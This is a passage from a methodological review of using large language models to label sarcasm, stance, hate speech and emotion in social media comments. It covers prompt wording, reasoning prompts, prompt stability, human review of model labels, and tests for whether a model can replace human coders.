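| Neutral | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Depersonalised | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

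All twelve estimates of opposition to abortion are too low. Safety language lowered Mistral's estimate from 43.9% to 37.1% and reasoning raised it to 53.9%, so choosing between two sensible prompts could change the result by about 17 percentage points. Qwen's estimate rose slightly with safety language and fell from 43.9% to 40.7% with reasoning. Qwen's changes amount to only six and nine of the 280 tweets, respectively, and may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that reasoning helps in general.

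Kotte calls this pattern "neutrality bias" and relates it to training that favours socially acceptable answers. A simpler possible cause is that a small model misses indirect opposition and therefore chooses "none". Looking only at tweets that state their opposition outright would help to separate the two causes, because neutrality bias would push the labels for those tweets towards "none" as well.

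With the neutral prompt, macro-F1 for irony was 0.80 for Zephyr, 0.75 for Qwen and 0.62 for Mistral. For emotion, where the choices were anger, joy, optimism and sadness, all three models scored 0.75 or 0.76. Zephyr was the best at irony but the worst at stance, where it scored 0.47, so a good irony score isn't a good reason to trust a model's stance labels. Kotte gives these scores only for the neutral prompt, so we don't know whether any of the framings helps with irony or emotion.

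Models this small do not represent frontier models, as Kotte also points out. In ContentBench, the larger Gemma 3 models recognised far more of the hard sarcasm than the smallest one. The ten newer models that Arslan tested on TweetEval's irony tweets also scored higher than Kotte's three models. On emotion, Arslan's models showed no clear improvement over Kotte's, although the two tests used different samples.

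### A correct total made of wrong labels

Zephyr's estimate of hate speech with the neutral prompt was 43.0%, exactly the true share. Yet it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The prevalence identity shows how these errors produce the right total:

0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 ≈ 0.294 + 0.136 ≈ 0.43

Of the 500 tweets, 215 were hateful. Zephyr missed about 68 of these and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 harmless ones, so the number it labeled hateful was about right. A researcher who checked only that number would conclude that the model was excellent, although more than a quarter of its labels were wrong.

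The errors cancel only at one prevalence, where the number of misses equals the number of false alarms:

p = false alarm rate / (miss rate + false alarm rate) = 0.239 / (0.316 + 0.239) ≈ 0.43

This collection happens to have almost exactly that prevalence. In a thread where 10% of the comments were hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of 28%. A true gap of 20 points between groups would shrink to about 9 in the estimates.

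The reasoning prompt cut Zephyr's miss rate from 31.6% to 20.2%, and the published total of 47.0% implies that the false alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 22%. The total still became less accurate, because the two kinds of error no longer cancelled out. A researcher who chose the prompt with the most accurate total would therefore have chosen the one with worse labels.

### Definitions and label sets

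Kotte's prompts listed the labels without defining them. Few experiments change only the definitions, so there is little evidence about how much definitions help. In Green and colleagues' study, GPT-4 missed nearly all the content threats even though the prompt defined them. Instructions for unclear cases can also affect results, as the fallback rule in the Bengali study may have done.

The list of labels limits what a model can answer. With TweetEval's four emotions, nobody can label the flood comment as contempt or amusement, which is partly why it gets labelled "anger". In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues tested a GPT-4 model from November 2023 on three datasets with 7, 11 and 28 emotion categories. They sampled 500 texts from each, weighting two of the samples towards rarer emotions, and excluded the few texts that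 GPT-4 refused to label.

GPT-4's answer exactly matched the existing human label for about three-quarters of the texts in the collection with 7 emotion categories, but for only about a tenth of those in the collections with 11 or 28. Most of this gap probably arises because the first collection allowed only one emotion per text and the others allowed several, so a single extra emotion prevented an exact match.

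Niu and colleagues showed people both sets of labels for the texts where the two differed, without revealing which came from GPT-4. The evaluators often preferred GPT-4's labels, even though its automatic scores had been no higher than those of small models trained on human labels. The researchers conclude that a longer list of labels to choose from allows more precise descriptions, and that GPT-4 handles long lists particularly well.

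This is good evidence that a mismatch with the reference label is not always the model's mistake. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the label list's length, because each list was used with different texts (descriptions of personal experiences, tweets or Reddit comments). The evaluators were readers, so their preference does not show what the writers felt. For the personal experiences, the reference label is the emotion the writer reported, so an evaluator who rejects it is overruling the writer. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same comments with short and long lists, then merge the long list's labels into those of the short list.

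Researchers can also ask about one emotion at a time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) compared a single prompt that requested all 24 labels at once with 24 separate yes-or-no questions. They used 10,000 Polish texts, nearly half of them news, and two small models that they had first trained on the task. These are F1 scores:

| Label | Gemma 3 1B, all at once | Gemma 3 1B, one at a time | PLLuM 8B, all at once | PLLuM 8B, one at a time |
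|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Angry | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Sad | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Surprising | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Disgusting | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Asking a separate question about each label raised the smaller model's score on 21 of the 24 labels. The larger model gained on 14, but its losses on labels such as "surprising" and "disgusting" were bigger than most of its gains. The format made almost no difference for irony. Separate questions need not take 24 times as much computation, because the software can store its processing of the instructions and the text and process only the last few words anew for each question.

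The reference labels came from another model, DeepSeek-V3, which had answered all 24 questions at once. If answering them together causes particular errors, the test counts those errors as correct, which favours the single prompt. Langner and colleagues also found that separate questions did better on emotions the model had not been trained on, a setting closer to how most social scientists use an LLM annotator. Part of that advantage comes from avoiding badly formatted answers.

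### Examples from the wrong place

Examples in a prompt can show a model how the researcher distinguishes the labels, but they can also teach it patterns that don't carry over to other texts. In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 3B on 150 sarcastic texts in each of American, Australian and Indian English. The models could call a text sarcastic and explain why, call it not sarcastic, or say they needed more context. One of the prompts included five examples from the American collection.

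With those examples, Llama recognised 69% of the American sarcasm, up from 61%, but its score fell from 55% to 35% on the Australian texts and from 49% to 42% on the Indian texts. Gemma's scores hardly changed. Telling the models which country a text came from, without giving examples, raised scores by two points in three cases and six in the fourth.

A researcher can instead pick different examples for each comment. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrieve the three sarcastic and three sincere posts most similar to the one GPT-4o has to label, and have the model explain why each is sarcastic or not. GPT-4o then plans an analysis, carries it out in several separate calls and labels the post. Retrieval raised macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.87 on the SemEval irony tweets but did not change it on dialogue from television shows.

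Nearly all the remaining errors on the tweets were false alarms. The published figures imply that the system missed about 1% of the ironic tweets but called about 22% of the non-ironic ones ironic. It would therefore label 53% of the tweets ironic, compared with 40% in the reference labels.

Zhou and colleagues trace one such error. In a tweet labelled "not ironic" in the reference data, one user told another, who had apparently written about himself in the plural, that "you'll get that". The system retrieved two mocking tweets that resembled this one mainly because they also mentioned other accounts, and the planning step then described the new tweet as "indirect mockery". Later steps found only mild irony, but the system still gave sarcasm a probability of 0.85. Adding more steps didn't correct the mistake, because each step passed its ironic interpretation to the next as context.

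### Reasoning prompts designed for sarcasm

In *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues compared a plain prompt with several reasoning methods. The simplest, "chain of thought", lets the model reason step by step in its own way. The researchers also designed a set of methods called SarcasmCue. In one, "chain of contradiction", the model identifies the surface sentiment, then the writer's intended meaning, and answers "sarcastic" if the two do not match. In another, "graph of cues", the model collects clues such as punctuation, exaggeration and cultural background until it is confident enough to answer.

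A chain of contradiction would detect sarcasm in the flood comment because the wording is positive but the comment is a complaint. It would miss the irony of the mother who praises tidy children while looking at a messy room, because she means what she says. It could also mistake a polite lie for sarcasm.

In *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2024) based their prompt on theories of irony, including Clark and Gerrig's pretence theory. In one call, they prompted the model to analyse what the speaker implies, assumes and intends, whether the tone is positive, whether the speaker is pretending, and how the literal and implied meanings differ. In a second call, they prompted it to review that analysis and label the text as sarcastic or not.

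This table compares the accuracy of each method on the SemEval tweets and on MUStARD, a collection of film and television dialogue.

| Collection | Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Chain of contradiction | Graph of cues | Pragmatic metacognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 58.9% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 86.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1% | 71.6% | 82.3% | 76.9% | 81.5% |
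| | Llama 3 8B | 49.4% | 49.4% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| MUStARD | GPT-4o | 67.2% | 58.1% | 69.4% | 70.7% | 79.4% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.8% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 54.6% | 54.2% | 54.9% | 52.8% | 53.5% |

Unguided reasoning lowered accuracy or left it about the same in every row. Across Yao and colleagues' four collections, GPT-4o's average macro-F1 was 0.68 with the plain prompt, 0.56 with chain of thought and 0.71 with chain of contradiction. Since both reasoning prompts make the model work step by step, the benefit of chain of contradiction probably comes from its rule about what counts as sarcasm. If so, a plain prompt with a good definition might achieve much of the same gain, but the researchers did not test one.

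The largest gains in the table are also the least certain. Lee and colleagues took the plain-prompt scores from the earlier paper instead of running the plain prompt themselves, so the 23-point gain for GPT-4o may partly reflect different model versions, settings or ways of reading the answers. GPT-4o's plain-prompt score on the SemEval tweets was also low, only four points above the 60% it would have got by labeling every tweet as not ironic. Claude started higher, and the pragmatic prompt raised its score by six points on the tweets but lowered it by two on the dialogue.

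These prompts can also raise accuracy on sarcastic posts by making a model more likely to label any post sarcastic. Yao and colleagues found that chain of contradiction, graph of cues and a related method tended to mislabel sincere posts as sarcastic more often than they missed sarcasm. Mislabeling sincere posts would reduce accuracy more in most threads, where sarcasm is rarer than in these test collections.

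Singh and colleagues adapted the pragmatic prompt for their three varieties of English. Gemma then detected 91% of the Indian sarcasm, up from 59%, and 94% of the Australian sarcasm, up from 70%. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that always answered "sarcastic" would have scored 100%. The adapted prompt also has the model draft an explanation of the sarcasm before checking whether the text is sarcastic.

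Gemma's answers to the Indian texts are another reason for caution. With the plain prompt, Gemma asked for more context 43 times out of 150. With the pragmatic prompt, it did so only 13 times, although it had received no new information. Letting it search the web reduced the number to 4, which is easier to interpret as an improvement because a search can explain an unfamiliar name or phrase. However, the pragmatic prompt also raised GPT-4o's average quality rating of Gemma's explanations of these texts from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. Gemma may already have had the information needed to explain many of the jokes but not used it until the prompt led it through the steps. Adding sincere Indian and Australian texts to the test would show how much of the gain is real.

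### Rewriting the sarcasm first

A researcher can have one model rewrite a sarcastic post literally and another label the rewrite instead of the original. The flood comment might become "The city has neglected the drains, and the road is under water again." A classifier that relies on the wording would label that version negative.

Bhargava, Radaideh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Language Nuances on Sentiment Analysis*, used 5,929 tweets about nuclear power, 43% of which two human judges had labelled sarcastic. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the tweets without sarcasm, telling it to keep their meaning and sentiment. Three older models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral) then classified the sentiment towards nuclear power. The researchers had trained these classifiers on labelled tweets, so the experiment changes the text and not the classifier's prompt.

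| Training data | Accuracy on original tweets | Accuracy on rewritten tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power tweets labelled by software | 50–53% | 68–70% |
| General tweets | 41–48% | 47–53% |
| Altered copies of the human-labelled tweets | 77–82% | 79–84% |

Rewriting the tweets helped most when the classifiers had seen little sarcasm in training. Classifiers trained on human-labelled tweets gained only one to three points, and they were already far more accurate on the original tweets than the other classifiers were on the rewritten ones.

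Rewriting also moves the hard part of the task to GPT-3.5, which has to recognise the sarcasm before it can remove it. Bhargava and colleagues did not ask GPT-3.5 to label the tweets directly, so it is unclear whether a separate classifier was needed. Some of the gain could also come from tidier language. In a separate experiment, paraphrasing unclear tweets with no instruction about sarcasm raised the accuracy of similar classifiers by three to six points. If GPT-3.5 misreads a sincere post as mockery, the classifier cannot detect the error because it never receives the original.

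A literal version of a comment leaves out too much for labeling emotion. For example, "The city has neglected the drains" keeps the complaint but omits the joke, which contained most of the evidence for choosing between anger, contempt and amusement.

### Reasoning that finds irony, and may invent it

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection*, give a model a tweet and a proposed stance, which may be wrong, and prompt it for three explanations of why that stance could be right. The model then reflects on the flaws in those explanations. Finally, it changes nouns in the tweet until the proposed stance would fit. The researchers repeat these steps for "favour", "against", "neutral" and "irrelevant".

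In one of their published cases, a tweet calls industrial waste and fuel debris "wonderful elements" that the government will pour into rivers and seas. It also praises the savings on cleaning staff and mentions the support of the writer's "fish friends". The prompt includes the proposed reading that the writer favours sewage discharge. The model's argument for this reading already suggests heavy irony, and on reflection the model rejects it, as most readers would, because the praise is absurdly exaggerated.

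The other case is less clear. The writer of the tweet predicts that Donald Trump will win the election because no official understands business as well as he does, and adds that Kamala Harris may become the first female president but never the first "business president". The prompt includes the suggestion that the writer favours Trump. The model's reflection includes the objection that success in business does not guarantee success in politics, and raises the possibility that the praise is mockery or that the writer prefers Harris. Its final answer is "favour". The reference label is "neutral" because the researchers interpret the tweet as mocking Trump without supporting Harris.

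They conclude that the model detected the sarcasm but relied on the false assumption that everyone must support one candidate or the other. But the tweet could be sincere. The model's main evidence for mockery was the weakness of the argument, and people often make weak arguments for candidates they like. If the tweet does mock Trump, "against" would be at least as good a label as "neutral" when he is the target. Settling these questions would require more evidence about the writer, which even a fluent analysis of irony can't provide.

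The prompt's wording encourages such doubts. The question is whether the proposed stance is reasonable, but the required answer format opens with the statement that it is unreasonable and leaves space for three objections. A model that follows the format will object to a correct stance as readily as to a wrong one.

The overall scores do not show how often this happens, because Huang and colleagues did not score sarcastic tweets separately. Their full system reached an F1 of 0.84 on the English SemEval stance tweets, but it passes the model's reasoning to trained classifiers that make the final decision. With prompting alone, DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.84 on those tweets when it argued for and then criticised each stance, and 0.82 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On the researchers' own Japanese tweets, the scores were 0.75 and 0.72. The method therefore gave a small gain over ordinary reasoning,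 but the study did not test a prompt without reasoning, so we cannot tell whether reasoning helped at all.

### Measuring prompt stability

Reasonable prompts can give different results, so a researcher needs to know how far her own results depend on wording. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, offer a way to measure this, with software that automates it. The procedure treats each version of the prompt as if it were a separate coder:

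1. The researcher writes a prompt.
2. A separate paraphrasing model produces versions of it that should mean the same.
3. The LLM annotator labels the same comments with every version.
4. The software calculates Krippendorff's alpha across the versions.

The researcher also runs the original prompt repeatedly and calculates alpha across the runs, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. Barrie and colleagues used 30 runs on up to 500 texts for each task. In a May 2026 version of the paper, they apply the method to six collections and about 3.1 million labels. For tweets about Trump, they compare the labels "for" and "against" with a set that adds "none", to test whether the extra label makes the answers less stable.

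The paraphrases need checking by hand because they can change the meaning of the question. If the codebook treats sarcasm as a narrower category than irony, "Is this comment sarcastic?" and "Is this comment ironic?" are different questions, and a model could score low for giving different answers that are both correct. The paraphrasing model has a setting that makes its versions more varied, but this also makes such changes in meaning more likely.

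*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a similar check on part of the data and describes it as a possible shortcut to judging whether a model can do the task. A low stability score can spare researchers the hand-labelling, because a pipeline whose answers change with trivial rewording is not ready for use. A high score cannot replace hand-labelling, because stable answers can still be wrong. Zephyr's estimates of opposition to abortion stayed between 25.0% and 29.6% under all four of Kotte's framings, when the true share was 67.5%. Mistral's estimates varied much more but were all closer to the truth. Barrie and colleagues treat stability as a check to run before measuring accuracy.

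### What another prompt cannot fix

Varying the prompt can show which comments are close to the boundary between two labels, because their labels are the most likely to change. It can also show a bias that depends on the instructions, such as Mistral's sensitivity to safety language. The spread of the estimates across prompts gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty in a result, but the true error can be much larger because every prompt may produce the same mistake.

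Rewording the prompt cannot supply missing context, such as the video someone was commenting on. If the model cannot interpret romanised Tamil or recognise a dry joke, asking for more reasoning may only produce a longer justification of the wrong label. Kotte recommends using prompt changes to diagnose errors rather than relying on them to correct errors, which fits the uneven gains in the other experiments.

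Testing many prompts and keeping the best one also tends to exaggerate its accuracy. Suppose a researcher tests 20 prompts on 100 labelled comments, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best would appear to be about 87% accurate by luck alone. In practice the prompts would share many errors, which makes the exaggeration smaller but does not remove it. The choice of prompt can also change a study's statistical conclusions, so picking the prompt that gives the most striking result would be even worse. To find out how accurate the chosen prompt is, the researcher has to test it on labelled comments that weren't used to choose it.

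## People and models coding together

Testing a prompt requires comments that people have labelled, so every project that uses an LLM annotator needs some human coders. Hybrid coding gives those coders a larger share of the work. They can check every label the model proposes, code only the comments that are difficult for the model, settle disagreements between models, or work with models to revise the codebook. These arrangements differ in cost and in which of the models' mistakes a person sees.

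### Checking every label

Having a person approve each label sounds like the safest arrangement, since nothing goes unread. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested it in experiments with 410 crowd workers. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people coded each excerpt for 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Each coder worked under one of four conditions:

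- The control group received no suggestions.
- A second group saw GPT-4's labels below the excerpt, introduced as "Suggested tags".
- A third group saw the same list, introduced as suggestions from AI.
- A fourth group found GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form.

In the control group, a majority of the five coders chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. In the groups with suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. Even if those groups chose every GPT-4 label that the control group chose, they must also have chosen about two-thirds or more of the ones it did not. Telling coders that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this.

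The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. The control group found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, which made it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. Coders who saw the plain list of suggestions found it in 19.

The suggestions also did not save time. Coders took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Coders with suggestions felt more confident in their answers than those without, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often.

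The experiment can't show which labels were better. Crowd workers may overlook themes in a long excerpt, and some suggestions may have drawn their attention to real ones. The experiment also didn't involve sarcasm, so nobody knows how strongly a coder who sees "favour" beside the flood comment would lean towards the literal reading.

### Why validation coders must work blind

Schroeder and colleagues next compared each model's labels, which stayed the same throughout, with those from different groups of coders. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group and 0.79 against coders who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama 3.1 70B, tested in the same way with its own suggestions, scored 0.44 and 0.79.

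A simple calculation shows how this happens. If a coder copies the model's label on a share s of the comments, and matches it on a share a of the rest by independent judgement, then

measured agreement = s + (1 − s)a

With a at 60% and s at 50%, the measured agreement is 80%. The extra 20 points come from the model agreeing with itself.

Coders whose labels are used to validate a model must work from the comment and its context, without seeing the model's label, explanation or confidence, or one another's labels. A batch made up only of comments that the model flagged as sarcastic would also reveal the model's label.

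High agreement between coders doesn't show that their labels are accurate if they all saw the same suggestion. All five coders chose 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A team can still use suggestions to produce its final labels, as long as it measures the accuracy of those labels on a separate sample that people coded without seeing any suggestions.

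### Cheaper labels with different errors

Blind coding costs money, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of it a model could replace. The researchers collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. Llama 3.3 70B picked out 25,974 about immigration, and GPT-5.2 labelled each of these as hostile to immigrants or not. Six crowd workers separately labelled 5,000 of them. The researchers then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on about 1,020 comments that at least three people had coded.

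| | Trained on human labels | Trained on GPT-5.2's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comments used for training | 3,800 | 25,974 |
| Cost of the labels | $316 | $43 |
| Macro-F1, range over four classifiers | 0.725–0.740 | 0.730–0.735 |
| False alarms, one German classifier | 124 | 243 |
| Misses, the same classifier | 87 | 21 |

GPT-5.2's labels produced F1 scores similar to those from human labels at about one-seventh of the cost, but this required more labeled comments. With the same 3,800 comments, GPT-5.2's labels produced F1 scores 0.016 to 0.035 lower than the human labels did.

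The two classifiers had almost the same F1 scores, but their errors were much less alike. The published scores imply that the coders labeled about 245 of the test comments, or 24%, as hostile. The classifier trained on human labels would label about 28% as hostile, and the one trained on GPT-5.2's labels about 46%.

GPT-5.2 applied the "hostile" label more broadly than the human coders did, even though its instructions were to choose "not hostile" when uncertain. It labelled 69% of comments about border control hostile, compared with 6% for the coders. One of the disputed comments in that group was "Who opened the borders?", which criticises politicians without describing immigrants. So a fallback rule does not always lead to too few positive labels, although it may have done so in the Bengali sarcasm study.

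Part of the gap may come from differences in the instructions. Coders first answered whether a comment concerned immigrants or immigration, then whether it portrayed the group negatively, while GPT-5.2 received a single definition covering both. The test labels also favour the classifier trained on human labels, because the same coders produced both sets of labels using the same two questions.

Some comments have no clear label. One reads "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by the word *Leitkultur* (the idea that immigrants should adopt a dominant national culture) and a clown emoji. The writer is defending immigrants if the emoji is meant to mock *Leitkultur*, but ridiculing tolerance if it is meant to mock the first sentence. Neither human coders nor models can tell which without more evidence about the writer.

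### Sending people the uncertain cases

Many teams would prefer to let the model label the easy comments and give people the rest. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, tried two ways of finding the difficult ones with GPT-3.5. They asked for the same label in seven formats, such as a plain instruction, a true-or-false question and a multiple-choice question, and measured how much the answers varied:

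entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers that gave a particular label. Seven identical answers have an entropy of 0, and a four-to-three split has an entropy of about 0.68. The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 1. With each measure, they kept the model's labels for the comments on which it seemed most certain and had people label the others.

The researchers trained a small classifier on each mixture of labels. These are its macro-F1 scores for stance in tweets about abortion:

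| Share labelled by GPT-3.5 | Chosen at random | Chosen by stated confidence | Chosen by low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Using entropy to divide texts between people and GPT-3.5 scored higher than dividing them at random, except when the model labelled everything, but none of the gains on stance was statistically significant. Giving GPT-3.5 any of the stance tweets lowered the score, whereas it could label 40% of the news-topic texts with no loss. The evaluation treated the human labels as correct, so it could not show an improvement over them.

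Stated confidence was a poor guide on some tasks. GPT-3.5 gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 94% of the news items, so the scores did little to distinguish them. Repeating the same prompt also helped little, because the answers seldom changed.

Newer models may state their confidence more accurately, but in 2026 the German study found that the classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels made false alarms with higher confidence than the one trained on human labels. A review of low-confidence comments would therefore catch fewer of these false alarms.

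### Settling disagreements between models

A team can also run two models and have people decide only the cases where the models disagree. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), with 11,024 utterances from an American podcast. GPT-4o and Llama 3 labelled the transcripts and disagreed on 2,884 utterances, or 26%. Two doctoral students in phonetics judged these using the audio, with a kappa of 0.58 between them, and a third person settled their disagreements.

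The researchers tested the method on television dialogue that people had already labelled. A classifier using text and sound had an F1 of 70.8% when trained on the human labels, 61.8% when trained on GPT-4o's labels, and 67.4% when trained on GPT-4o's labels after people had resolved the disputed ones. Resolving those labels therefore recovered more than half of the loss.

That result concerns speech, and the reviewers could use evidence that a written comment lacks. They labelled one podcast line sarcastic partly because of a playful, hesitant "so, uh". They also read the models' explanations before deciding, so the review was not blind.

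No person reviewed the labels of the other 8,140 utterances, on which the models agreed. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these may contain errors. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one model is wrong whenever two models disagree, so

share on which both are wrong = (error rate 1 + error rate 2 − disagreement rate) / 2

On the television dialogue, GPT-4o and Llama 3 were wrong about 33% and 36% of the time. If they made as many errors on the podcast, where they disagreed 26% of the time, both would be wrong on about 21% of the utterances. People who reviewed only the disagreements would miss those errors, even if they decided every disputed case correctly. The real share is probably lower, because some of the television labels depended on facial expressions that the models could not see, but low disagreement does not by itself mean that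 the labels are accurate.

### When models agree on the literal reading

Sending comments to people only when models disagree fails when the models take the same sarcastic comment literally. In ContentBench, 47 of 59 models took the ironic post about synchronised gestures for genuine praise. Two of these 59 models picked at random would agree on the wrong label 63% of the time and disagree only 33% of the time. On the hard set, GPT-5 Nano recognised 4.6% of the sarcasm and Gemma 3 4B recognised 1.0%, so both missed the sarcasm in at least 94% of the same posts.

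The Bengali comments show the same problem in real data. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini flagged so few comments as sarcastic that reviewers who read only the comments the models disagreed on would not have seen at least 14 of the 35 sarcastic ones, even if every flag had been correct. Adding Claude could have brought more of them to a reviewer. A second model helps choose comments for review only if it makes different mistakes, and models from different companies may make the same ones. In the New York experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better than either matched the control group's.

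Routing texts to people when a model's answers vary will still catch some sarcastic comments. *CoAnnotating* examined texts on which GPT-3.5's answers varied widely across seven prompt formats and found sarcasm and incomplete sentences among them. But it examined only those texts, so it could not count the sarcastic comments that GPT-3.5 misread the same way in every format.

People may also be unable to label a comment without its context. In *CaBSALLM*, Abolhasani, Mousavi and Hu (2026) sent people the live-stream chat messages for which repeated model labels conflicted. Most of the conflicts depended on context, such as whom a viewer was addressing. For example, "classic" could be a plain description, an inside joke or a sarcastic criticism, depending on what the streamer had just done. The researchers then gave the model neighbouring messages and a profile of the streamer. Its average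 F1 was 0.87, no higher than that of a slower method they adapted for comparison, so the overall scores do not prove that context improves labels. The paper does include individual cases in which the added context corrected an error.

### Revising the codebook together

Some disagreements come from vague definitions, which people and models can try to improve. In Zhao, Tan and colleagues' *SCALE* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o play social scientists. They code a batch of 20 texts, discuss their differences for up to three rounds, and propose changes to the codebook before the next batch. Human experts can join only the discussion or both the discussion and the revision, and can either advise the models or give them binding instructions.

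Accuracy rose with expert involvement in all four tasks where this was tested. With binding instructions at both stages, it rose from 0.63 to 0.77 for emotional support in comments about cancer, and from 0.91 to 0.96 for emotions about the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The first gain is about six more texts labeled correctly out of 40. Accuracy on the Flint task is high partly because it also counts every emotion that a model correctly leaves out.

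These scores measure how the experts and models performed together, because the experts commented while the models were discussing the texts used for scoring. To find out whether the revised codebook is better, a researcher would have to test it on new texts with a model that receives no further help.

The models readily added examples and clarifications to the codebook but were poor at changing its categories. For the Flint comments, they kept all twelve emotions through every revision, while the experts dropped two that overlapped with others. For code-mixed comments, it seems sensible for models to draft examples and flag unclear rules while people decide which categories exist. A model may misinterpret a local idiom that it proposes as an example.

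### Comparing the model with one more coder

Whatever the arrangement, the team has to decide whether the model is good enough to replace some human coding. An F1 of 0.7 is hard to judge when people disagree among themselves. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with individual coders instead. Their test needs at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts:

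1. Leave out one coder and calculate, for each text, the share of the remaining coders whose label the model matches.
2. Do the same for the coder left out.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as that coder, and how often the coder does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test statistically whether the model's rate is higher than the coder's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the cost of human coding.
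5. Repeat this for every coder, correcting for the number of tests.

The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.2 for experts, so a model can pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it would replace. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten collections, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some prompt. But on ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, every model failed on four of ten qualities, often ones that required emotional or contextual understanding.

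When a class is rare, the test can pass a model that never detects it. Suppose three coders unanimously label five of 100 comments sarcastic, and a model labels none of them sarcastic. The model ties with each coder on 95 comments and loses on five. Its deficit of 0.05 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.1, so it passes against all three coders. Calderon and colleagues provide a variant for unbalanced labels, which a study of sarcasm should use.

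*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer version for projects in which different people code different comments. The test repeatedly replaces one of each comment's three human labels with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. In the example above, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.48, so the model would fail.

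Across 18 models and 20 collections, 35% of the combinations tested passed the test with a standard reasoning prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. On EPIC, an irony collection, alpha among people was only 0.20. Substituting labels from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite raised it to 0.24, and substituting labels from Gemma 3 4B lowered it to −0.06. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when agreement is very low.

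Both tests measure agreement with the other coders, so if two of three coders miss a local insult, a model that also misses it will score better than the coder who recognised it. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, models that followed the larger of two groups of coders usually passed. The researchers suggest testing each group separately, which requires at least three coders per comment from each group. Neither test is valid if the coders have seen the model's labels.

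### A procedure for a code-mixed corpus

The following steps draw on these findings and those on multilingual comments. None of the studies above tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for individual steps varies.

| Step | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| Recruit coders who know the community and its languages | Mostly inferred. Readers who shared an American author's background matched the author's emotions only slightly better, and no test covers mixed comments. |
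| Show the original post and the thread above the comment | Partly tested. Readers recognised irony more often after seeing the remark it echoed, but not in a labelling study. |
| Use separate fields for sarcasm, target, stance and emotion | Inferred. In the TikTok pilot, coders did not consistently follow a single broad definition, so the researchers split it into two questions. |
| Offer "ambiguous", with a reason | Mostly inferred. One study had coders name the categories they were torn between, but did not test whether this improved the labels. |
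| Have two people code each comment blind | The effect of showing suggestions is tested, though on themes in English speech. Double coding is standard practice. |
| Audit a random sample of confident labels | Inferred from the errors that models share or make confidently. |

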